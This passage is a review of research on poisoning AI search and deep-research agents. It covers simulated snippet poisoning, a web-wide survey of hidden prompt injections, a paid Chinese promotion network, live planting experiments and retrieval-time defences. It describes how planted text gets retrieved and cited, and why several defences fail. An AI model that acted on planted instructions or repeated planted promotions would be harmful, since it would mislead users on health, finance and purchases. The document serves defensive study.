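In the main test, the program added about 13 words to the short snippet that the search engine returns for each page. The researchers altered either the most frequently retrieved user-generated page on a topic, the three most frequently retrieved, or every page in one section of a site, such as a single Reddit community. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports.

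| System | Pages altered | Exposure | Reports citing an altered page | Reports naming the product | Naming rate given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | Three | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Co-STORM | Site section | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
| STORM | One | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | Three | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
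| STORM | Site section | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
| OmniThink | One | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | Three | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink | Site section | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

With one altered page, OmniThink's exposure rate was 57.4% and its naming rate was 37.8%, so about 22% of all reports named the product (0.574 × 0.378 = 0.217). Altering a whole site section raised exposure to 86.4% but lowered the naming rate to 23.1%, so the share of all reports that named the product fell slightly, to about 20% (0.864 × 0.231 = 0.200).

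The paper's abstract reports that one altered page led to citations in 38% to 51% of reports, but these figures match the last column of the table, which counts product mentions among exposed runs only. Across all runs, between 34% and 61% of reports cited the altered page and between 22% and 37% named the product. The abstract also attributes citation rates of 30% to 53% to poisoning an entire Reddit community. Those figures are also the rates at which reports from exposed runs named the product, and they come from a test with three altered pages. Luo and colleagues repeat the 38% to 51% figure as a citation rate in their review.

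The percentages also seem to leave out some of the 176 questions. STORM's results for one altered page match 109 exposed runs out of 143, and 143 questions remain after removing the 33 about supplements, for which STORM never retrieved the target page. With those 33 included, exposure would be 62% and the product would appear in 30% of reports.

### Differences between systems and topics

STORM retrieved the most pages per question and had the highest exposure, which makes sense because each extra result is another chance to retrieve the altered page. But retrieving more genuine text didn't necessarily protect the report. With one altered page, planted words made up 0.1% of the text Co-STORM retrieved in a typical exposed run and 3.1% of the text OmniThink retrieved, yet Co-STORM was more likely to name the product.

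This probably has more to do with how each system handles retrieved text than with how much it retrieves. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its notes, so its reports cited the altered page whenever a search returned it. OmniThink's second retrieval step often discards the planted text.

The topic also made a large difference. The next table shows how often exposed runs named the product when the researchers altered one page.

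| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Brunch restaurants | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Dating apps | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Cancelling Comcast | 41.2% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Comparing vacuum cleaners | 14.3% | 18.2% | No exposure |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that an unknown roadside service fits easily into a list of alternatives, while an unknown cryptocurrency makes the model more suspicious. The vacuum cleaner questions asked for a comparison of two named products, which left little reason to mention a third. Most topics had only 11 questions, so a few runs could change these percentages considerably.

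### How realistic the simulation is

The simulation made some things easier for the attacker. The researchers chose each target page from records of the same system answering the same questions. An outsider could run the open-source agents to find likely targets, but would have to guess the users' questions. The program that wrote the planted text also saw 80% of the questions on each topic, rather than only the topic. Seeing those questions can't have affected exposure in the main test, because the search engine chose the pages before the program added anything.

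The simulation's treatment of snippets is a more serious problem. It always included the planted text in the snippet, but a real search engine selects only a few words and may leave out a new comment on a long Reddit thread. The simulation also assumed that moderators never deleted the text and that the search engine always indexed the edit.

A second test avoided the problem with snippets by giving the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. The researchers added a longer planted text, about 130 words, to the end of each thread, where it was least likely to be noticed. They altered three pages per topic, so the fairest comparison is with the three-page snippet test.

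| System | Exposure, snippets | Exposure, full threads | Reports naming the product, snippets | Reports naming the product, full threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 66.1% | 35.7% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 87.5% | 75.6% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 78.7% | 61.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

The share of reports that named the product fell by a third for STORM and by about half for the other two. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that full pages dilute the attack without neutralizing it, but their comparison with the one-page snippet test makes the drop look smaller. For Co-STORM, nearly all of the drop came from lower exposure. Once exposed, it named the product 52.5% of the time, compared with 61.9% with snippets.

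### More varied questions about supplements

The 176 questions were largely rephrasings of a few originals, which makes recurrence more likely. Zhang and colleagues later ran a test with more varied questions, after moderators of Reddit communities about supplements reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation. They collected posts from the previous two years in which people asked whether to take a substance, whether it was safe or whether others had tried it. They kept only substances with little reliable evidence behind them. Using GPT-4o-mini, they turned the posts into questions for a research agent, then removed near-duplicates, which left 460.

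The experiment tested only Co-STORM, again with short snippets. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text in 99 runs (21.5%) and cited it in its notes in 97 of those. It named the invented supplement in 46 reports, or 10% of the total.

Once Co-STORM had retrieved the planted text, it named the product 46.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the main test with one altered page. But it retrieved the planted text only about a third as often as in that test, so the variety of the questions protected users mostly by reducing exposure. Even this lower exposure rate may be higher than the rate for supplement questions in general, because questions taken from Reddit posts are probably more likely than others to lead a search engine back to Reddit.

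### What commercial agents cite

Zhang and colleagues also put the 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. These services search on their companies' own servers, where an outside program can't alter the results. Testing the full attack would have required posting false claims on real websites and waiting for search engines to index them, which the researchers considered unethical. They therefore recorded only which pages the finished reports cited.

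| Service | Citations | Citations of user-generated pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 748 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 5,157 | 623 | 12.1% |

Gemini cited 102 user-generated pages in answers to more than one question on the same topic, and each of the 11 topics had at least one such page. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's service in answers to 19 questions. That video's page would be a promising target for an attacker who could add text to it, though the researchers couldn't test whether Gemini reads comments there or whether they would affect its answers.

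OpenAI's agent may retrieve many user-generated pages and cite few of them, or it may leave them out of its searches. Its reports would look the same in both cases, so the three citations don't show that it rarely reads such pages. None of the studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had tested a poisoning attack on a commercial deep research product from start to finish.

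## Observation of live AI search

Studies of live AI search use real web pages and commercial tools, but each covers only part of the process. Some show that planted text is online (placement), and others show that an AI tool lists the page as a source (citation). Very few document harm, such as a user losing money. Outsiders can seldom observe retrieval, because most commercial tools don't show which pages they read but don't cite.

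Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, could see which pages ChatGPT retrieved for a set of very hard research questions. Their sample contained 229 pages that it cited and 9,358 that it retrieved but didn't cite. The gap is probably smaller for everyday questions, which need fewer searches, but the citation rate can still be far below the exposure rate.

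### Hidden instructions on websites

The April 2026 survey *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* examined where instructions to AI systems had been placed on the web, not whether AI search retrieved them. It covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million sites, using an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches, mostly in groups, because tutorials and news articles contain the same phrases. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions. They appeared on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across only 285 sites.

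Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows their aims, and one instruction can have several.

| Aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal or copyrighted data | 4,093 | 27% |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 20% |
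| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had put 81% of these instructions on their own sites, often to keep AI systems from copying their content rather than to attack users. Other contributors, such as people who post job advertisements, wrote 18%. Ordinary visitors wrote only 1.8%, for example in comments, so strangers seem to have rarely added hostile instructions to discussion threads in October 2025. The survey gives a lower bound because it could miss instructions in other languages, in disguised wording or behind a login. It also cites a Google report that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

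About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical data a server sends with a page. Header text probably does little to help a page rank in search, and a tool that reads only the page's text would never receive it. The survey didn't test whether any AI tool retrieves these pages.

The study did test how models respond to pages with planted instructions. The researchers gave 13 models 100 of these pages in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% on HTML, the code of the page. The HTML figure understates the models' tendency to follow the instruction because a fifth of those runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the model. Like the replay tests of agents, this experiment began after retrieval.

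The survey describes the instructions as long-lived because, among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. But this figure covers only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it leaves out sites that had removed theirs. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements.

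### Tracing a paid promotion network

In *GEOHUNTER* (November 2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues followed a commercial operation in China that publishes promotional articles for paying clients in the hope that AI assistants will retrieve them. They observed both the placement of these articles and their citation.

The researchers began by ordering two articles about an invented company from a GEO vendor. This gave them two accounts that they knew had published paid articles. One was on Bilibili, a video site that also hosts text, and the other was on the news platform 360kuai. Their program then repeated the same steps many times:

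1. A language model picked out the names of possible clients from an account's headlines.
2. The program kept distinctive names that ordinary writers seldom mention.
3. It searched for those names on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, the publishing platform of the search company Baidu.
4. It accepted an account into the network if the account was still active in 2025 or later and showed at least one sign of coordination. The signs were promoting several clients, sharing headlines about a client with another account, and posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
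5. It collected the headlines of accepted accounts and started again.

The researchers stopped searching each platform once they were finding few new accounts. They had found 3,755 accounts and collected the articles of 2,016. After they excluded 31 genuine news outlets, 1,985 accounts remained, with 466,357 inferred promotional placements among about 733,000 articles.

The researchers know of payment only for the articles they ordered, and inferred it for the others. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the headline. The program classified the rest by the headline's format or wording, or by the account's history. A human reader agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles.

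Tang and colleagues tested the account rule on a checked sample of 72 accounts and report a precision of 92.3%, meaning that this share of the accounts it accepted belonged to the network. That is only slightly better than accepting every account, which would have scored 90.3% because 65 of the 72 belonged to the network. The rule rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts, so some of the 1,985 accounts counted may have no connection to the network. The count could also be too low. The researchers estimate that they found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts their method could reach, and it can't reach accounts whose headlines contain none of the names searched.

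The timing of the posts is better evidence of coordination. For 98 of 175 smaller clients on Bilibili, accounts wrote about the client in the same weeks more often than chance would explain. The result held when the researchers left out accounts that had entered the network only because of closely timed posts. Some pairs of accounts on different platforms also repeatedly published the same headlines, the second typically 32 minutes after the first.

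The network's accounts have almost no audience, with a median of nine followers on Bilibili, so the articles depend on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers. Most of the articles promote ordinary consumer products and services. Health products account for 17% of the placements for smaller clients and financial services for 14%, and bad advice in either field can harm people.

### Three levels of attribution

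In October 2026 the researchers put ten buyers' questions to nine assistants, usually three times each. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in a category that the network promotes, such as road bikes or liver pills. The answers to those nine questions cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could download. The share of these pages that came from the network depends on how strictly one attributes pages to it.

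| Level | A page counts if | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A network account wrote it | 4.5% |
| Extended | It meets the strict test, its headline matches a network article about the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | It meets the extended test or names the client anywhere | 20% |

Suppose a bicycle brand is a client. An article by a network account on Baijiahao counts at the strict level. A copy on a news portal counts only at the extended and broad levels, and an independent review in a cycling magazine counts only at the broad level. The strict share therefore misses copies, and the broad share includes honest journalism. Counting a page at any level doesn't prove that anyone paid for it. Removing known errors, such as articles by genuine news outlets, lowers the strict share to 3.9% and the extended share to 5.8%.

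The next table gives the shares for each assistant. Its last two columns come from a separate set of 14 questions, each about a category in which a client had run a long campaign.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the category leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | Not scored | Not scored |
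| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

The overall strict share of 4.5% is mostly due to Wenxin, which took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, its owner's platform. For the other eight assistants combined, the strict share was only about 1%. The paper concludes that every assistant cites the network's articles, but the evidence doesn't establish this for ChatGPT, because all of its matches were pages that merely named a client and could be genuine coverage. The researchers reached ChatGPT and Gemini through developer interfaces, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the newer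 models that consumers used in late 2026.

### Why naming rates do not prove cause

Across the 14 questions, eight assistants named the network's client in 52% of 334 answers and the category leader in 68%. The study can't show how much the articles raised the visibility of the clients, which were little-known brands, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the articles. The campaigns had a large effect if that rate was 5%, but almost none if it was 50%.

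A fair test would compare the clients with similar brands that ran no campaign, or compare each client's naming rate before and after its campaign. The category leaders are a poor substitute because they differ from the clients in fame, sales and press coverage. A company that can pay for months of promotion may also advertise elsewhere and attract genuine reviews. The questions also favoured the clients, because the researchers based them on headlines from the network's articles. The 16-point gap between clients and leaders is uncertain too. With only 14 questions, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 37-point advantage for the leaders to a 7-point advantage for the clients.

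In the first set of questions, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it, and in 15% of the others. This fits the idea that retrieved articles influence answers, but a well-known brand will also appear more often in both the sources and the answers. The number of articles didn't predict how often assistants named a client. Five clients, including those in exam preparation and home storage devices, appeared in at least 79% of answers, while four others, including those in cat food and air conditioners, appeared in at most 17%. A separate test of 40 clients also found no link between the number of articles and how often assistants named a client. A few articles might be enough for the full effect, or other causes might matter more.

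Tang and colleagues state in their abstract that their work demonstrates the effectiveness of this kind of promotion, but the data support only associations, which is how they later describe the results.

One bicycle campaign comes closer to showing influence. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming the brand, many of which put it at the top of a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Asked to rank road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs, and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Gemini repeated the claim from a network article. But Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. The researchers can't tell which page first made the claim.

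The network's articles didn't always prevail. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a regulator's penalty against it, even though the network had published articles defending the company.

### Invented topics on real websites

Researchers can establish cause more firmly by publishing new material and watching for it in AI search. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* with ten AI search tools, four from the English-language web and six from the Chinese-language web. They observed placement, citation and the use of planted details in answers.

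The researchers first asked AI search tools 120 questions in March 2026 to map which sites they cite. Six to ten of each tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish, although professionals may have written the cited pages. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms. Both steps were easy or moderately difficult on 15 of them. Reddit, the most-cited site for Google's AI search and Grok, was one of the harder platforms because new users need approval points from other users and moderators are strict about deleting posts.

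In April the researchers published 27 articles about three topics, on nine platforms that the tools often cited. Each article contained markers, such as made-up names or numbers, that neither the tools nor a web search had returned beforehand. They then questioned all ten tools every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Later answers with a citation | Later answers with a marker |
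|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion in an existing debate about technology | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The last two columns cover only tools that cited an article on the topic, from the day they first did so. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker.

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four English-web tools (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) cited the concept. Four Chinese tools also cited it. Southern also reported that the other topics mostly failed, which was true of the other two topics in the main test. But in a follow-up with ten more invented topics and only three posts per topic, nine topics produced at least one citation or marker, and 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post.

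These results fit the idea of a competition level, because planted articles competed with genuine pages on the opinion topic but not on the invented concept. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics also differed in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

The choice of site seemed to matter too. In all five comparisons of similar articles, the article on a frequently cited site appeared in AI answers before the one on a rarely cited site. None of the forty posts on the researchers' self-hosted blog were cited within a week. Site reputation or slow indexing could explain this.

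The researchers deleted the 27 planted articles after eleven days, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao still cited the invented concept on each of the next four days. Moderators who delete planted text may therefore protect users only after a delay.

The team also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research method. The vendor had 13 posts online within 28 minutes, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them, including its markers. This shows that a cheap service can work, but one purchase is not enough to estimate how often it does.

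Guerra and colleagues tested weaker placement by planting a single page for each of 56 invented claims. They studied data voids, subjects with little or no reliable material on the web. One page claimed, for example, that small aircraft are always red. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, nearly always as a citation. The tools attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used.

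The rate was 42.3% for the 41 pages that were on an established site or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, compared with an average of 31% for all pages. Those 41 pages account for practically all the successes, so the other 15, which the researchers left for search engines to find, must almost never have appeared.

The questions also made the attack easier because they contained the invented term or claim. The study assumes that someone has already told users what to look up. A parent who asks about a named hoax supplement is much easier to reach than one who asks which supplements are safe. One planted page about a heavily covered news story appeared in only 11.1% of answers, but one page isn't enough to establish a pattern.

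### Reported campaigns and official responses

Harm is the hardest stage to document. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man and an accomplice took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The man allegedly used manipulated Google AI Overviews to pass as a professional American football player. The case links planted text to financial loss, but the $1.3 million doesn't measure how much the AI answers contributed to the deception.

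While tracing the promotion network, Tang and colleagues excluded 335 accounts that they attribute to a different operation. These accounts mostly advertised fake customer-support numbers. The researchers saw the numbers posted but did not observe whether an assistant gave one to a user. Guerra and colleagues cite research that attributes the appearance of pro-Kremlin disinformation sites in chatbot answers to a lack of other material, not to a campaign to flood the web.

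On March 15, 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme showed a paid GEO service getting major AI assistants to recommend, within days, an invented product as the best in its category. The broadcast covered the whole process from placement to recommendation, but as a demonstration, it did not show how often such attempts fail.

Chinese law already required advertising to be recognizable as such, and an official guide applied this rule to unlabelled online promotion in 2024. On April 30, 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. In its September 2 bulletin, the regulator named malicious generative engine optimization (GEO) marketing as a form of AI data poisoning.

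These measures had not visibly shrunk the network by late October. The number of Bilibili accounts publishing promotional articles each month didn't fall after the broadcast, though the share of headlines promising a ranking, the format shown on television, fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Account operators may have used the format less to avoid attention, or because their clients wanted something else. According to Tang and colleagues, official action has targeted individual vendors and articles, but a single client's articles can come from almost 200 accounts.

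Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search, but that enforcing them at the source is difficult.

### Live and simulated rates

The live studies measured different things, so their percentages don't form a single scale.

| Study | Stages observed | Main rate |
|---|---|---|
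| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Placement | 8 pages per million contained an instruction |
| Tang and colleagues | Placement, citation | 4.5% to 20% of cited pages |
| Liu and colleagues, main test | Placement, citation, use | 17.5% of answers cited a planted article |
| Liu and colleagues, ten more topics | Placement, citation, use | 32.4% of answers cited a planted article |
| Guerra and colleagues | Placement, citation, use | 31% of answers cited, used or listed the planted page |

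All of these are lower than the 57% to 76% exposure rates that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found when they simulated one altered page per topic. However, the exposure rate for their more varied supplement questions was 21.5%.

Part of the gap arises because the GEOHunter figures are per page and the simulated figures are per run. If an answer cites ten pages and one is planted, planted text makes up 10% of the citations, but the user has still been exposed to it. Counted by answer, 64% of GEOHunter's answers to the nine category questions cited at least one page that named the client. That looks much closer to the simulation, but it is an upper bound on the share of answers citing planted pages because it includes genuine coverage.

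Placing text was harder in the live tests than in the simulation, which altered pages that its agents were already retrieving. In the live tests, researchers had to get new pages indexed and selected, and some pages never appeared. The simulation also left out another obstacle, Reddit's restrictions on new accounts.

The live tests had their own advantage because most of their topics were invented and faced almost no competition, whereas most of the simulation's topics had many genuine pages. A live rate of about 30% for an invented term therefore can't be assumed to hold for a popular question. The opinion topic is the closest live equivalent to a popular question, and only three of ten tools cited an article on it.

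The hidden-instruction survey differs even more from the simulations because its rate of eight pages per million is for the whole web, not for the pages that searches return. The chance of encountering a hidden instruction could be close to zero for most searches and much higher for a search that leads to one of the 285 affected sites. Nobody has yet measured how often ordinary searches by AI agents lead to those sites.

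## Tests of defences that inspect the text or change the query

An agent's operator can try to keep planted text out by inspecting what the retrieval step finds or by changing the query. These defences judge a text by its wording or embedding, whereas source blocking and reliability weights depend on where it came from. Any of them can discard genuine text by mistake (a false positive), so a fair test also measures how well the system works when nobody attacks it. It should include an adaptive attacker as well, who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Few of the studies below did both.

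### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose scores low and strings of unrelated words score high, so a perplexity filter removes texts that score above a chosen threshold.

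Researchers proposed perplexity filters to catch the garbled passages that machine optimization tends to produce, and the filters can work well on those passages. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Documents from Natural Questions averaged 143. Adding text optimized by a 2023-style attack raised the average to 989 when the target retriever was Contriever and to 5,726 when it was ANCE. But documents that simply contained the user's query averaged 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten to rank well averaged 74, so a filter would pass both. Even the optimized text averaged only 113 when the target was Multilingual E5, though few of those texts reached the search results.

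Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested the filter on the kind of text they had planted in their simulated Reddit threads. They compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary snippets of the same length, using three measures: GPT-2's perplexity, how highly GPT-2 ranked each actual token among its predictions, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related models.

The results are given as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen planted snippet a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The three measures scored between 0.62 and 0.68, which is poor, and those scores apply to a detector that treats fluent text as suspicious, because the planted snippets were more fluent than the ordinary ones. A normal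 perplexity filter treats fluent text as safe, so it would score between 0.32 and 0.38, worse than random guessing. It would tend to remove real people's comments and keep the advertisement.

Reversing the perplexity filter wouldn't make it useful. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a threshold that catches half of the planted snippets would also remove about 31% of the ordinary ones. If one snippet in 100 were planted, 98% of the snippets it removed would be ordinary.

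Findings from other studies conflict on how much planted text differs from genuine documents. Chang and colleagues found that their optimized text had higher perplexity than genuine documents. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found considerable overlap between planted and genuine text, and disputed an earlier claim that the two differ markedly. The results probably depend on how the attacker wrote the text, which the defender can't control.

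### Rewording the query

In a paraphrasing defence, a language model rewords the user's question before the search, in the hope that text prepared for the original wording will no longer match. But embedding models are meant to give differently worded versions of a question similar embeddings, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning will stay close to the planted text as well as to the genuine answers.

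Paraphrasing the query lowered the retrieval rate of Chang and colleagues' attack by less than 10 percentage points on most of their collections. Without the defence, the planted item reached the top 5 for 94% of questions on average. Their example paraphrase is mild, since it replaces "open" with "establish" but keeps "US bank account", "from my home" and "taxes on the money". A more extensive rewrite might disrupt the attack more, but would also be more likely to change what the user asked.

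Rewriting can change a question more when the question depends on earlier conversation. Zhang, Xin and colleagues, whose 2025 benchmark compared 13 attacks, also simulated five-turn conversations in which the last question referred back to earlier ones. The system rewrote that question as a self-contained query before searching. The attacks did worse than on single questions, which the researchers attribute to the rewriting. This result is better evidence about ordinary conversations than about paraphrasing as a defence, because nobody asked the question in the form the attacker had prepared for.

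Some systems search only when they need to. One system in the same benchmark, FLARE, first drafts an answer and searches only if the language model assigned that draft a low probability. Attacks succeeded much less often against it, because planted text can't affect an answer written without retrieval. This wouldn't help an agent that has to search, such as one looking for this week's apartment listings.

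### Grouping similar results

An attacker who plants several texts for one question often makes them alike, so their embeddings lie close together. Suppose an agent retrieves five texts about brake noise, and four praise the same invented spray in nearly the same words. The embeddings of those four form a tight group, and the embedding of the fifth, a genuine repair guide, lies apart from them. A defence can look for such groups and remove them.

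Zhou and colleagues built TrustRAG around this idea. Its first stage divides the retrieved texts into two groups with k-means, which places each text in the group with the nearest average. It then measures how much wording the texts in each group share and removes a group if they share a lot. Otherwise it keeps the group, so that it doesn't discard genuine texts because of a single planted one.

In the second stage, a language model writes out information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining texts, discards what conflicts or seems irrelevant, and selects which source to rely on. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer on Natural Questions, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the model.

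| Planted texts among five results | No defence | Grouping alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |

Grouping alone did little against a single planted text, because it had nothing to form a group with. With GPT-4o, grouping lowered the attack's success rate only from 39% to 35%, and the second stage lowered it to 4%. Most of the protection against single-document attacks therefore comes from the language model's own knowledge, after the planted text has already been retrieved.

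That also affects how to read TrustRAG's accuracy without an attack. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the defence raised accuracy from 76% to 84%, but GPT-4o also answered 76% of these questions correctly with no retrieval. A test in which retrieval adds nothing can't show whether a defence preserves the benefit of retrieval. For a question about a company's own files or yesterday's news, the model would have little knowledge to use in place of retrieved text. Grouping alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on HotpotQA from 82% to 76%.

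The full defence made three model calls per question instead of one and took about twice as long. Zhou and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who succeeded in 1% to 9% of cases. The test covered only one kind of adjustment, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who prepares for both stages.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) does the grouping earlier, dividing the whole corpus into clusters and excluding documents packed too tightly around a cluster's centre. This could catch planted texts even if only one of them ranks high for a given query. It could also exclude genuine documents, since the natural hubs that Radovanović and colleagues studied sat near the centres of clusters.

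### Seven defences on the same questions

The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues provides an independent test of TrustRAG and six other defences. Paraphrasing and the perplexity filter work as described above. A third defence removes texts with unusually long embeddings. The other three leave retrieval alone and change how the language model uses the results:

- InstructRAG tells the model to explain how the texts support its answer, and to rely on its own knowledge if they seem useless or harmful.
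- RobustRAG has the model answer from each text separately, then builds a final answer from the keywords those answers share.
- AstuteRAG has the model write down what it knows and merge that with the retrieved texts.

The next table gives attack success rates on the original Natural Questions. The last column gives accuracy in the test of Phantom. Phantom's planted text never reached the top 5, so this column shows roughly how much each defence reduces accuracy when no planted text is retrieved.

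| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG-AK | JamInject | AgentPoison | Accuracy with no planted text retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 88% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 83% | 88% | 48% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 89% | 85% | 100% | 96% |
| Embedding-length filter | 61% | 89% | 85% | 100% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 62% | 7% | 4% | 98% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 26% | 53% | 49% | 84% |
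| AstuteRAG | 58% | 69% | 8% | 8% | 95% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 82% |

The last column somewhat exaggerates how much the defences lower the system's score. The researchers chose questions that the undefended system did not refuse, so almost any change to the system could only lower its score. They also added a trigger phrase to the questions, which may have made them harder to paraphrase. Differences of about three points are not meaningful, because the two filters scored 96% even though they removed no genuine text in this test.

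Paraphrasing helped only against AgentPoison, probably because rewording breaks up the trigger phrase the attack depends on. It was also the most costly defence tested.

On Natural Questions, the perplexity filter's threshold was so lenient that it produced no false positives but missed all of PoisonedRAG's texts. The filter did better against AgentPoison on other collections, lowering the attack's success rate from 100% to 57% on HotpotQA and to 40% on MS MARCO. Zhang and colleagues explain that a large corpus mixes many kinds of writing, so no single threshold suits all of it. Some of their detection figures can't be right. In one case they report no false positives or false negatives but only 22% accuracy, so the rates at which the system gave the attacker's answer are better evidence.

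The test of the embedding-length filter was unfair because the benchmark used cosine similarity, which ignores length. Attackers therefore had no reason to produce the signal that this filter detects.

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly stopped JamInject and AgentPoison, which cause refusals, but not the attacks that supply a false answer. A model can easily detect an unhelpful refusal, but a plausible false answer looks like any other answer. RobustRAG protected better against false answers, but it reduced accuracy when there was no attack. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy without an attack fell from 76% to 45% on Natural Questions, and from 82% to 54% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. RobustRAG also made 11 model calls per question and took about 12 times as long as an undefended system.

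TrustRAG stopped by far the most attacks, but the benchmark made them easy for its first stage to catch. Judging by the retrieval figures, the researchers planted five texts per question, even for CorruptRAG, which needs only one.

In the benchmark, TrustRAG also discarded many genuine results, a serious problem that its own tests had not shown. When no planted text was present, its first stage discarded 26% of the genuine results on Natural Questions, 31% on HotpotQA and 50% on MS MARCO. The losses were larger when the researchers added five correct texts for each question. On that version of Natural Questions, TrustRAG discarded between 78% and 100% of the genuine results, depending on the attack, and often removed everything the search had returned.

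This is probably because the added texts all began with the same question and supported the same answer, which made them look like a coordinated attack. Independent web pages vary more, so false-positive rates are probably lower on the open web. The rates measured here may be realistic for news agency stories that many newspapers reprint, or for successive versions of a manual.

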